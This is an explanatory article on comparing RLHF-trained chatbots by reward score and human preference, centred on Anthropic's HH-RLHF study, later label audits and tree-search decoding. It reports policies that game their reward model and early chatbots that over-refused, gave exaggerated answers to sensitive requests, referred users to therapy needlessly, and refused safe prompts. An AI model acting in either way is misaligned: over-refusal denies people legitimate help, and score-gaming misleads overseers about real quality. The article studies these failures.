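# Comparing helpful and harmless chatbots by reward-model score and by human preference

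## What reward scores, win rates and decoding methods are

A helpful and harmless chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further, on human judgments of its answers, so that it assists its users and declines to help them do harm. Researchers usually compare two such chatbots in one of two ways. They may average the scores each chatbot's answers get from a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to give an answer a single number. Or they may show a judge many pairs of answers, one from each chatbot, and report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a given chatbot's answer. Much of this work uses HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers marked the more helpful, or the more harmful, of two answers.

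The chatbots being compared may differ in their training or only in their decoding method, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Chatbots with the same weights can write different answers if they use different decoding methods.

### One prompt, start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a white shirt, and it writes two answers. One recommends detergent and cold water, and the other recommends a hot wash. The person picks the first, and that choice is one data point.

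In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual procedure for training on choices like this one, known as RLHF. Developers start from a language model that can already follow requests, collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used RLHF to build the assistant behind the HH-RLHF data.

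After training, someone still has to choose a decoding method and decide how to evaluate the generated text. Either choice can change the result of a comparison.

### From choices to scores

A person who picks one answer over another reveals an order and nothing more. To turn many such choices into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that a judge picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)), and the formula becomes:

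P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, A's predicted win rate is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the exponential of −1 is about 0.37, so the win rate is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A 2-point gap gives about 88%, and a 0.1-point gap gives 52.5%.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. For each pair of answers, they compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

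The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Answers that score 2.3 and 1.3 give the same 73% as answers that score 102.3 and 101.3, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that the constant can even be different for every prompt. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about laundry and subtract 5 from every answer about tax law, and it would fit the human choices equally well. A reward score of 3 is therefore neither high nor low in itself, and two chatbots' average scores are comparable only if both answered the same prompts, so that each prompt's constant cancels out.

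Doubling every score leaves the reward model's ranking of answers unchanged, but it turns the gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted 73% to 88%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that only the order has to be right for improving a chatbot, so a reward model can work well for that purpose even if the sizes of its gaps are arbitrary. Reading a gap as a percentage is safe only if someone has compared the model's predictions with people's real choices, and gaps from different reward models can't be compared directly.

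Two answers can earn equal scores for quite different reasons, because a single score combines many factors. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert lists these as helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the screen the annotator worked on.

### From scores to a policy

The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. Developers give it prompts, score each finished answer with the reward model, and change the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO also trains a value model, a network that uses a partly written answer to predict the return for the finished one.

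A policy that chases the score without restraint can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward, in proportion to the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) between the policy and a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take each possible output, find the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, and average those logarithms, weighting each by the new probability:

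KL(new, old) = sum over outputs of new × log(new / old)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. Researchers often call it "KL distance", but it is not a true distance, because swapping the two distributions generally changes the result. Bai and colleagues gave their KL penalty a weight of only 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

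### From a policy to text

To produce an answer, a trained policy gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) at each step, and a decoding method picks one. In the wine stain example, suppose the policy has written "Treat the stain with" and only five tokens can follow: "salt" with probability 50%, "water" 25%, "detergent" 15%, "vinegar" 7% and "bleach" 3%.

Plain sampling draws from these probabilities unchanged, so three answers in a hundred will recommend bleach. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "salt", so it gives the same answer every time.

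Temperature adjusts decoding between the two. The decoder divides the model's raw scores for the tokens by a number t before converting them to probabilities. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these methods, explains that t = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged and t near 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Values above 1 flatten the distribution. In the example, t = 0.5 raises the probability of "salt" to 73% and lowers that of "bleach" to 0.3%. At t = 2, the probability of "bleach" rises to between 8% and 9%.

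Nucleus sampling excludes unlikely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, called the nucleus, rescales those probabilities to sum to 100%, and samples from the set. With p = 0.8, "salt" and "water" total only 75%, so the nucleus also includes "detergent" and leaves out the other two tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) after studying text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They found that searching for the most probable continuation produced loops of repeated phrases, while plain sampling produced incoherent text. They traced the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. An older remedy, top-k sampling, keeps a fixed number of tokens. They objected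 that the number of sensible next words varies from step to step, and the nucleus grows and shrinks accordingly.

Unlike these methods, best-of-n uses a reward score. It draws n complete answers, scores each with a reward model and keeps the highest. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires generating n times as much text, plus the scoring. Suppose the reward model's score depends only on the word chosen here, with "detergent" at 1, "salt" at 0, "water" at −1, "vinegar" at −2 and "bleach" at −3. With n = 4, the final answer recommends detergent whenever at least one of the four drafts does, which happens 48% of the time, up from 15% with a single draft.

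Reward-guided decoding uses a reward model while the answer is still being generated. In the version that Welleck and colleagues describe, the decoder takes the k most probable next tokens, scores the unfinished answer with each one attached, adds that score (times a weight) to the token's raw score, and samples the next token. Other versions work on chunks of several tokens. In all of them, an ordinary reward model may score unfinished answers inaccurately because it was trained on finished ones, so some methods use a value model.

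The table shows every method applied to the wine-stain example. For reward-guided decoding, the example uses k = 3, a weight of 1 and the same scores as for best-of-n.

| Decoding method | salt | water | detergent | vinegar | bleach | Mean reward score | KL divergence from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50% | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% | −0.33 | 0 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
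| Temperature 0.5 | 73% | 18% | 7% | 1% | 0.3% | −0.15 | 0.14 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 56% | 28% | 17% | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Best-of-4 | 51% | 1% | 48% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Reward-guided | 50% | 9% | 41% | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Nucleus sampling raises the mean score by 0.22 here without using the reward model, because the tokens it removes happen to score badly. An experimenter who compared a new policy using nucleus sampling with an old one using plain sampling could mistake that gain for an effect of training. Decoding can affect real comparisons too. Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF-trained models gave more preferable answers without nucleus sampling, so they left it out when they compared models. The gaps between some of their earlier systems were then narrower than in the group's previous study. They named the change of decoding as the main difference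 between the studies, though a change in the crowdworkers or their expectations could have contributed.

Best-of-4 and reward-guided decoding produce rather similar distributions of answers, and PPO trains the model's weights toward much the same result. The policy that maximizes reward score minus a KL penalty has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's reward score divided by the penalty weight, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Both training and reweighting tokens during decoding can move a policy toward this form, so it makes sense to compare a trained policy with an untrained one that uses a more sophisticated decoding method.

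### Who judges, and what happens to ties

The easiest way to evaluate answers is with the reward model that the developers used for optimization, either to train a policy or to select among drafts, but this is also the least independent evaluation. Selecting answers for high scores favors good answers as well as bad ones that the reward model overrates. If the reward model in the example mistakenly scored "bleach" highest, best-of-16 would recommend bleach 39% of the time instead of 3%, and the average score would look excellent. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

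One safeguard is a held-out reward model, which the experimenters use only for evaluation, never for training or for choosing the text it scores. It will not share every error of the first reward model, but it may share some, especially if both learned from the same crowdworkers. Another option is an LLM judge, a language model that chooses among the answers or grades them. Lambert recounts how the early chat benchmarks replaced human evaluators with models such as GPT-4 because this was a cheap way to scale up. An LLM judge is an independent check on the reward model, but it is still a stand-in for people, so experimenters need to measure how well its judgments match theirs.

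People also serve as judges, and the other judges are meant to predict their opinion. Anthropic's crowdworkers talked with the chatbots and chose an answer at every turn. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena, a public voting site where users compare two anonymous models and may call the result a draw. After a draw, the site's rating system moves the two models' ratings toward each other. Human judgment is slow and costly, and people disagree. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

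A win rate depends on how ties are counted. Suppose that in 100 comparisons judges prefer B in 40, prefer A in 35 and see no difference in 25. Dropping the ties gives B a win rate of 40 out of 75, or 53.3%. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 52.5%, and counting ties against B gives 40%. Some papers report a win-tie rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins or ties, which is 65% for B and 60% for A. Both are above 50%, so a win-tie rate above 50% does not show that judges prefer a system.

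The basic Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Chatbot Arena's developers therefore treated a tie as halfway between a win and a loss. Extensions of the formula include ties directly. In one, a tie occurs when the difference between two noisy impressions of quality falls below a threshold.

The rule for handling ties matters most when two systems are close, which is when ties are common. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes each. Among pairs with a margin of 0.1 or less in those votes, the median tie rate was 21.1%. Dropping ties made these models look easier to tell apart than they were, although the margins were small under every rule.

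Some datasets contain no ties. In Bai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers marked their preference on a scale with no neutral point, and the researchers discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference on the scale. The remaining comparisons, when used to train a reward model, include few of the near-ties that two similar chatbots would often produce.

### From a higher score to a preferred answer

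Suppose method B scores 0.1 above method A on average over the same 100 prompts. The Bradley-Terry formula applies to a pair of answers, so putting the average gain of 0.1 into it, which gives 52.5%, may not correctly predict how often people would choose B. For example, B might score 0.5 lower on 80 of the prompts and 2.5 higher on the other 20. The mean gain is still 0.1, but applying the formula to each prompt and averaging the results predicts that people would choose B's answer only 48.7% of the time. A judge that always picked the higher-scoring answer would give B 20 wins out of 100.

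That calculation favors the reward model by assuming that its score gaps match the real probabilities of human preference, and that they still match for the kind of answer method B tends to produce. Both assumptions need testing. The smaller B's gain over method A, the smaller the error that could reverse their order, so a slightly higher score doesn't by itself show that people would prefer B.

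## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: predicted and actual preference

Bai and colleagues used their reward model's scores to predict how often people would choose a later version of Anthropic's assistant over an earlier one. They compared these predictions with the choices of crowdworkers who talked to both versions. Both measures rose during training, but the predicted improvement was larger than the actual one. The gap came partly from how the researchers measured the scores, and partly from the reward model and its training data.

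### How crowdworkers produced the comparisons

The crowdworkers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each of the chatbot's turns, they chose between two answers, from the same model or two different ones, and continued the conversation from the answer they chose. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons. On the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or for help with something like an essay, and chose the more helpful and honest answer. On the harmlessness task, they acted as red-teamers, trying to expose the model's faults by getting it to use toxic language or help with, say, a bank robbery, and they chose the more harmful answer. In training, the answer a red-teamer rejected was treated as the better one.

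Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers vetted them. The researchers judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and didn't check whether their choices matched anyone else's. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work.

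The 63% agreement between researchers and workers comes from a later check on about 320 comparisons. In this sample, the largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' choices did. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

The data came in three tranches, as better chatbots became available to write the answers:

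| Tranche | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model with best-of-n, usually n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF-trained models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

The starting model had gone through context distillation, which trains a model to answer as it would if a set of exemplary conversations preceded every request. The starting model wrote almost all the answers in the red-teaming data, so those data contain few skillful responses to harmful requests.

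### Putting scores and votes on one scale

To compare chatbots by human preference, Bai and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). The Bradley-Terry formula has the same shape but uses e in place of 10, so the two agree when

Elo difference = (400 / ln 10) × score difference ≈ 174 × score difference

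A reward gap of 1 point therefore corresponds to 174 Elo points, and a gap of 0.1 to about 17. In one of the paper's comparisons, crowdworkers preferred the final chatbot's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. That is worth about 49 Elo points, or 0.28 points of reward score. (The researchers cautioned that the result may not hold for real-world tasks.)

The researchers tested whether the predicted win rates, such as 73% for a 1-point gap, matched workers' actual preferences in comparisons kept out of training. They grouped pairs of answers by the gap between their scores and counted how often workers had preferred the higher-scoring answer. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that workers preferred the higher-scoring answer a little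 more often than the formula predicted.

This is good evidence that a reward gap can be read as a preference rate, but only for answers like those in the test. The researchers required that the scores lie within the range they had tested and that the chatbot's users resemble their crowdworkers. Reinforcement learning may break the first condition because it trains the chatbot to produce answers that score higher than the old ones.

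The reward model became less accurate at higher scores. The final version, trained on all three tranches, scored the worker's choice higher in 74% of held-out base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% of online comparisons. Bai and colleagues suggested that accuracy falls as answers improve because good answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two good answers tend to have similar scores.

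The predicted percentages can be right even when accuracy is lower. If every pair of answers had a gap of 0.7 points, for example, a perfectly calibrated model would be right 67% of the time. But the researchers also found that calibration worsened at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of data there. Two well-trained chatbots will usually produce pairs with high scores and small gaps.

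In a separate test on comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model scored the better answer higher 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong on three comparisons. In each, one answer expressed ignorance and the other was well written but subtly false. In the worst case, a question about US presidential elections, the reward model gave a much higher score to a detailed answer that got the number of electors wrong. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, which made it an unusual input for a reward model trained only on text from language models. Still, training a policy for high scores could uncover similar weaknesses.

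### Scoring a policy with the other half of the data

Asking people to compare many versions of a chatbot is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues first looked for such weaknesses without collecting new comparisons. They split the comparisons from the first two tranches in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then used PPO to train policies to raise the score from one reward model, and scored the same policies with a held-out reward model trained on the other half.

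Both scores should rise if a policy's answers are improving, but only the score from the reward model it trains against should rise if the policy is exploiting a quirk of that model. The researchers ran the test with policies and reward models in the same seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of answers before comparing.

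The two scores agreed closely early in training and then parted. In the paper's main example they stayed together up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave the higher score. Some of the later gain therefore belonged to that reward model's quirks. The split doesn't show that the answers were getting worse, which would require the held-out score to fall. (Later work on overoptimization measured where that happens.)

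Larger reward models were harder to exploit. When the researchers trained small policies against equally small reward models, the policies eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model. For much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence.

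The test probably understates the problem, because both halves of the data came from the same workers. If both reward models had learned to give high scores to plausible but broken web addresses, a policy that produced such addresses would score higher on both. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the reward models might share failures and called the experiments inconclusive. These runs also limited answers to 32 tokens, compared with 128 in the rest of the study.

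### What crowdworkers thought of the same policies

For a more direct test, Bai and colleagues saved snapshots of the final chatbots at various points in PPO training and had crowdworkers compare them two at a time in conversation. At each turn, both snapshots wrote an answer, and the worker's choice counted as a win for the snapshot that wrote it. The researchers discarded choices the worker was unsure about, then calculated the Elo ratings that made the remaining wins most probable.

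Anthropic also used the reward model to predict the ratings. Each snapshot answered the same set of held-out prompts, and the researchers averaged its reward scores and multiplied the differences between snapshots by 174. Workers did prefer the later snapshots, but by significantly less than these calculations predicted.

The researchers considered several causes. One was that the snapshots had written all the earlier answers in the live test, whereas the held-out prompts were existing conversations, mostly written with other chatbots, to which the snapshot added a single answer.

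Another was that score gaps may not add up. Suppose snapshot C scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above A. Each gap predicts an 88% win rate, and both predictions might be right. The total gap of 4 points predicts that C will beat A 98% of the time, but the real win rate could easily be lower.

The remaining possibility was that the reward model simply overrated the trained policy's answers compared with what people thought of them.

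To separate these causes, Bai and colleagues moved from the prediction to the votes in steps:

1. They took the average reward score on the held-out prompts, as before.
2. They had the same reward model score the answers from the workers' live conversations.
3. They had the reward model pick a winner in each live comparison, and calculated new Elo ratings from its picks.
4. They used the workers' own picks.

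The researchers attributed a significant proportion of the error to the change from held-out prompts to live conversations, but didn't give a percentage. Replacing average scores with picks made little difference. The remaining error was a gap between the reward model's picks and the workers' picks on the same answers.

Even that last gap could arise because people choose inconsistently, whereas a reward model's choice is always the higher-scoring answer. If workers ranked answers exactly as the reward model does but sometimes chose the lower-ranked one when two were close, their win rates would be nearer to 50% and the Elo differences would shrink.

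When a comparison uses a fixed list of prompts, a method's average gain may be accurate for those prompts but too large for the conversations people have with the chatbot.

The researchers collected the online tranche to get comparisons between high-scoring answers, where their reward model was weakest. To test its value, they trained one policy using 44,000 base comparisons and another using the same total, drawn equally from the three tranches. They trained both policies only for helpfulness and kept everything else the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained using the mixed data.

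Workers also rated answers from best-of-n, which generated n drafts with the starting model and chose the one scored highest by a reward model trained only on helpfulness. They rated the answers clearly more helpful as n rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. Each step quadrupled the number of drafts, so this is weaker evidence about whether people would notice a small gain in score. Because best-of-n takes longer, the interface waited until both answers were ready before showing either, so that speed wouldn't reveal the method. Very roughly, the final PPO policies did as well as best-of-64 or better, but the best-of-n models came from an earlier stage of the project with different data and settings.

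The researchers presumed that nucleus sampling, which they had left out of the snapshot comparisons, hurt the trained models' answers because those models had been trained without it. A decoding method that improves a model without PPO training may therefore make a PPO-trained one worse. An Elo rating applies to a policy and its decoding method together.

### How one score can hide a trade-off

So far the reward score has stood for overall quality, but the assistant was meant to be both helpful and harmless. These goals conflict when someone asks for help with a robbery, since the most helpful answer is also the most harmful. Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, always with 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the test for the other.

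Reward models, especially large ones, could do well on tests of both helpfulness and harmlessness when trained on both. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest. A large reward model can apparently learn to recognize which kind of request it has received and score the answer accordingly.

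A good reward model didn't guarantee a balanced policy. Earlier in the project, many trained policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When the researchers looked at the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately, they found that the policy's harmlessness score had reached the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness score was still ordinary. They concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and underoptimized helpfulness.

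A single average score can hide this. Suppose a new policy refuses more often, which raises its score by 1 point on red-teaming prompts and lowers it by 0.4 on ordinary requests. Its average rises by 0.3 if there are equal numbers of each, but falls by 0.12 if 80% of the prompts are ordinary requests.

A policy can probably get a high harmlessness score just by recognizing harmful requests and answering with something like "I can't answer that", which takes far less skill than being helpful. The data collection made this problem worse. Red-teamers always continued the conversation from the more harmful answer, so after the first turn the data contained hardly any examples of a sophisticated response to someone with bad intentions. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to behave more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

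The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in PPO. The final assistant was very helpful and much less harmful than one trained only for helpfulness. But workers judging only helpfulness still preferred the chatbot trained only for that. The researchers recommended that others collect harmlessness data by having workers choose the best answer instead of the worst.

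### What later audits found in the labels

The public dataset spread widely, and other researchers began to check its labels. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of a pair. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the assistant refused or usefully explained the harm. In 44.5%, the assistant was harmless because it wrote nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it. The other 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. Only one person read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the results fit the shortage of good refusals that Bai and colleagues had described.

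To see what models would learn from such examples, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They tested them on XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and of safe ones that merely sound dangerous. After training on helpfulness data alone, the models almost never refused anything. Training on the full dataset gave these refusal rates:

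| Language model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 61% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 63% | 26% |

Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model is confused, so their refusal rates include confused responses as well as cautious ones. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. The researchers linked the difference to how often each group is mentioned in the red-teaming conversations. They argued that much of the apparent trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from poor data.

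Other audits looked for wrong labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF comparisons in different orders and averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. Many other gaps were near zero. One such pair seems to give little basis for a preference. A user wanted help with a running routine, and the answers were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?"

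The researchers then asked GPT-4 to label the validation data. It agreed with the original label for 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54% of those near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. Reversing the labels on the lowest-ranked training pairs produced better reward models. These results are fairly strong evidence of labeling errors, although a label that goes against the general pattern may also record a minority opinion. In line with this, *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that a reward model trained only on HH-RLHF pairs classed as robust led to better chatbots than one trained on all the pairs.

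Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, published CHH-RLHF, a cleaned version of the dataset. They had GPT-4 choose between the answers in each pair four times and kept the pairs where at least three choices agreed. They also removed pairs that were toxic, had identical answers or were missing an answer. GPT-4 reversed the original label on 20,938 of the 76,256 training pairs (27%). It marked 39% of pairs in the harmlessness test set as toxic.

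Their counts also show that labels become less certain as chatbots improve. Among the helpfulness test pairs they kept, GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworker on 76% of those from the base tranche, 68% from rejection sampling and 55% from the online tranche. The accuracy of Anthropic's reward model had also fallen across these tranches, but less steeply.

A high score on the cleaned test sets is best understood as agreement with GPT-4, whose choices are not ground truth either. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas workers on the helpfulness task had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, so some reversed labels may reflect the different instructions. The prompt template also always put the originally preferred answer first, so the counts would be inaccurate if GPT-4 tended to favor either position.

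By that standard, commonly used reward models varied widely, with accuracy on the cleaned base helpfulness test ranging from 25% for Beaver-7B to 80% for Starling-34B. Liu and colleagues also trained the same chatbot with PPO against four reward models of similar size. Beaver-7B gave the highest average reward during training but produced the worst chatbot, while Starling-7B gave the lowest and produced the best. They blamed inaccurate reward models, but different zero points alone would make these averages incomparable.

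Three human annotators compared each of these chatbots with the preferred answers in the dataset. The chatbots trained against Pythia-6.9B and Starling-7B both won 80% of the time, but the Pythia-6.9B chatbot lost 8% and the Starling-7B chatbot, which tied more often, lost only 2%. Starling-34B, a held-out reward model, scored the Starling-7B chatbot 0.2 points higher than the other on the mixed test set and 0.3 points lower on the helpfulness test set. A difference of that size evidently depended on the prompts, and the annotators never compared the two chatbots directly.

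Disagreement between annotators also limits how accurate a reward model can appear. In *RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) put this limit at 60 to 70% for test sets like Anthropic's. They cited Wang and colleagues, whose range for agreement between annotators is based partly on the 63% agreement in Anthropic's original study.

A reward model can, however, match one person's labels more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose everyone independently gives the "right" label with probability q. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². For that to equal 63%, q must be about 75.5%. A perfect reward model would then match a single worker's label about 75.5% of the time. If some response pairs are harder than others, the limit is somewhat lower.

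The results are close to this estimate. The best scores that Lambert and colleagues report are 75.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness test and 72.3% on its harmlessness test, both above the supposed ceiling. The model that scored highest on helpfulness, which its name suggests was trained on HH-RLHF, scored only 41.8% on harmlessness.

Random labeling errors threaten a comparison between two chatbots less than these accuracies suggest. They pull the win rate toward 50%, but with enough votes the better chatbot still comes out ahead. Errors that workers share are worse, because collecting more votes can make a wrong result look more certain. For example, most workers might like a response for including a web address that doesn't work.

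## Tree search over a PPO chatbot: a reward gain of 0.04

Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly compared chatbots whose weights differed. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023; not the Liu and colleagues who cleaned HH-RLHF) kept one chatbot's weights fixed and changed only the decoding method. Their method, PPO-MCTS, searches through possible continuations before choosing each token, using the value model that PPO trains alongside the policy. On HH-RLHF prompts, it raised the chatbot's mean reward score from 1.7176 to 1.7532, a gain of about 0.04. Its win rate with human raters was 5 percentage points higher than ordinary decoding's.

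Tree search improved both human preference and reward-model scores, which is some evidence that the method helps. But the experiment changed more than one thing at once and lacks the baselines needed to show how much of the gain came from the search.

### The value model that PPO leaves behind

For an unfinished answer, the value model predicts the reward score the finished answer will receive, minus the KL penalties still to come. PPO uses these predictions to determine whether an answer turned out better or worse than expected. After training, developers usually keep the policy and either discard the value model or don't release it.

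Liu and colleagues considered it a waste to discard the value model after PPO training. Unlike most reward models, the value model was trained on unfinished text. It was also trained on this particular policy's outputs, so it predicts how well this policy, rather than another writer, will finish a sentence.

PPO-MCTS uses those predictions in Monte-Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known from the Go-playing program AlphaGo. MCTS searches several moves ahead, mostly exploring moves that seem good but occasionally trying one that doesn't. In PPO-MCTS, a position is the prompt plus the text so far, a move is the next token, and the goal is a high return instead of a win.

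### How the search picks one token

Before writing each token, the decoder builds a tree. The root is the text so far, each branch adds one token, and each node below the root is the resulting text. The decoder keeps a visit count N and a mean value V̄ for every node, and for every branch it keeps Q, an estimate of the return from choosing that token. It then runs a fixed number of simulations, S, each with four stages.

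The select stage starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × p(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

until it reaches a node that the search hasn't explored. Here s is the current text, a is a candidate token, s′ is the text with that token added, p(a | s) is the policy's probability for the token, and c is a constant that the experimenters set. This is the PUCT formula. Q favors tokens that have led to good text so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tokens that the policy considers likely but the search has seldom tried. A token's bonus shrinks with each visit to it and grows slowly as the search visits other tokens.

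In the expand stage, the decoder gets the policy's next-token probabilities at the selected node and adds the k most probable tokens as branches.

In the evaluate stage, the value model estimates the return for the selected node. If the text there is complete, the decoder uses the actual reward score instead. Some versions of MCTS generate the rest of the text at this point to evaluate the node, but Liu and colleagues skip that to save time.

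The backup stage carries the estimate back to the root. For every node and branch on the path, the decoder makes three updates:

- Q(s, a) becomes r + γ × V̄(s′)
- V̄(s) becomes the average Q of the branches from s, weighted by their visits
- N(s) goes up by 1

Here r is the reward for a single step, which consists only of the KL penalty before the last token, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. These updates raise the estimate for a token that leads to a promising phrase several tokens later.

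After S simulations, the decoder samples a token with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the token's visit count and τ is a temperature. At τ = 1, a token with twice the visits is twice as likely to be chosen. As τ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most-visited token approaches 1. The decoder then searches again for the next token.

In the wine-stain example, the policy has written "Treat the stain with", and with k = 3 the search considers "salt" (50%), "water" (25%) and "detergent" (15%). Suppose the answer ends with the next word, there is no KL penalty or discount, and c is 1. The finished answers get the same reward scores as before, 0 for salt, −1 for water and 1 for detergent. An accurate value model would rate the unfinished text at −0.33, the mean score under plain sampling, and Q starts at that value for all three words.

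In the first simulation, the PUCT formula gives salt −0.33 + 0.50 = 0.17, water −0.08 and detergent −0.18. The decoder visits salt and finds that its score is 0. The visits then add up as follows:

| Simulations run | Visits to salt | Visits to water | Visits to detergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Detergent gets its first visit only in simulation 11, when its bonus has finally grown enough to make up for its low probability. The search finds that it scores 1 and spends every remaining simulation on it. Greedy decoding would have written "salt", and so would a search that stopped after 10 simulations. After 20, detergent leads by 10 visits to 9, and a decoder that takes the most-visited token writes "detergent". One that sampled with τ = 1 would still write "salt" 45% of the time. (In a longer answer,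 a repeat visit to "salt" would explore the words that might follow it.)

### A starting value for untried tokens

Standard MCTS gives an untried move a value of zero. Liu and colleagues instead start each new branch at V, the value model's estimate for the text the branch extends. They made the change because Q values in PPO can reach the tens, and in early experiments starting at zero often made the search explore so little that it behaved like greedy decoding.

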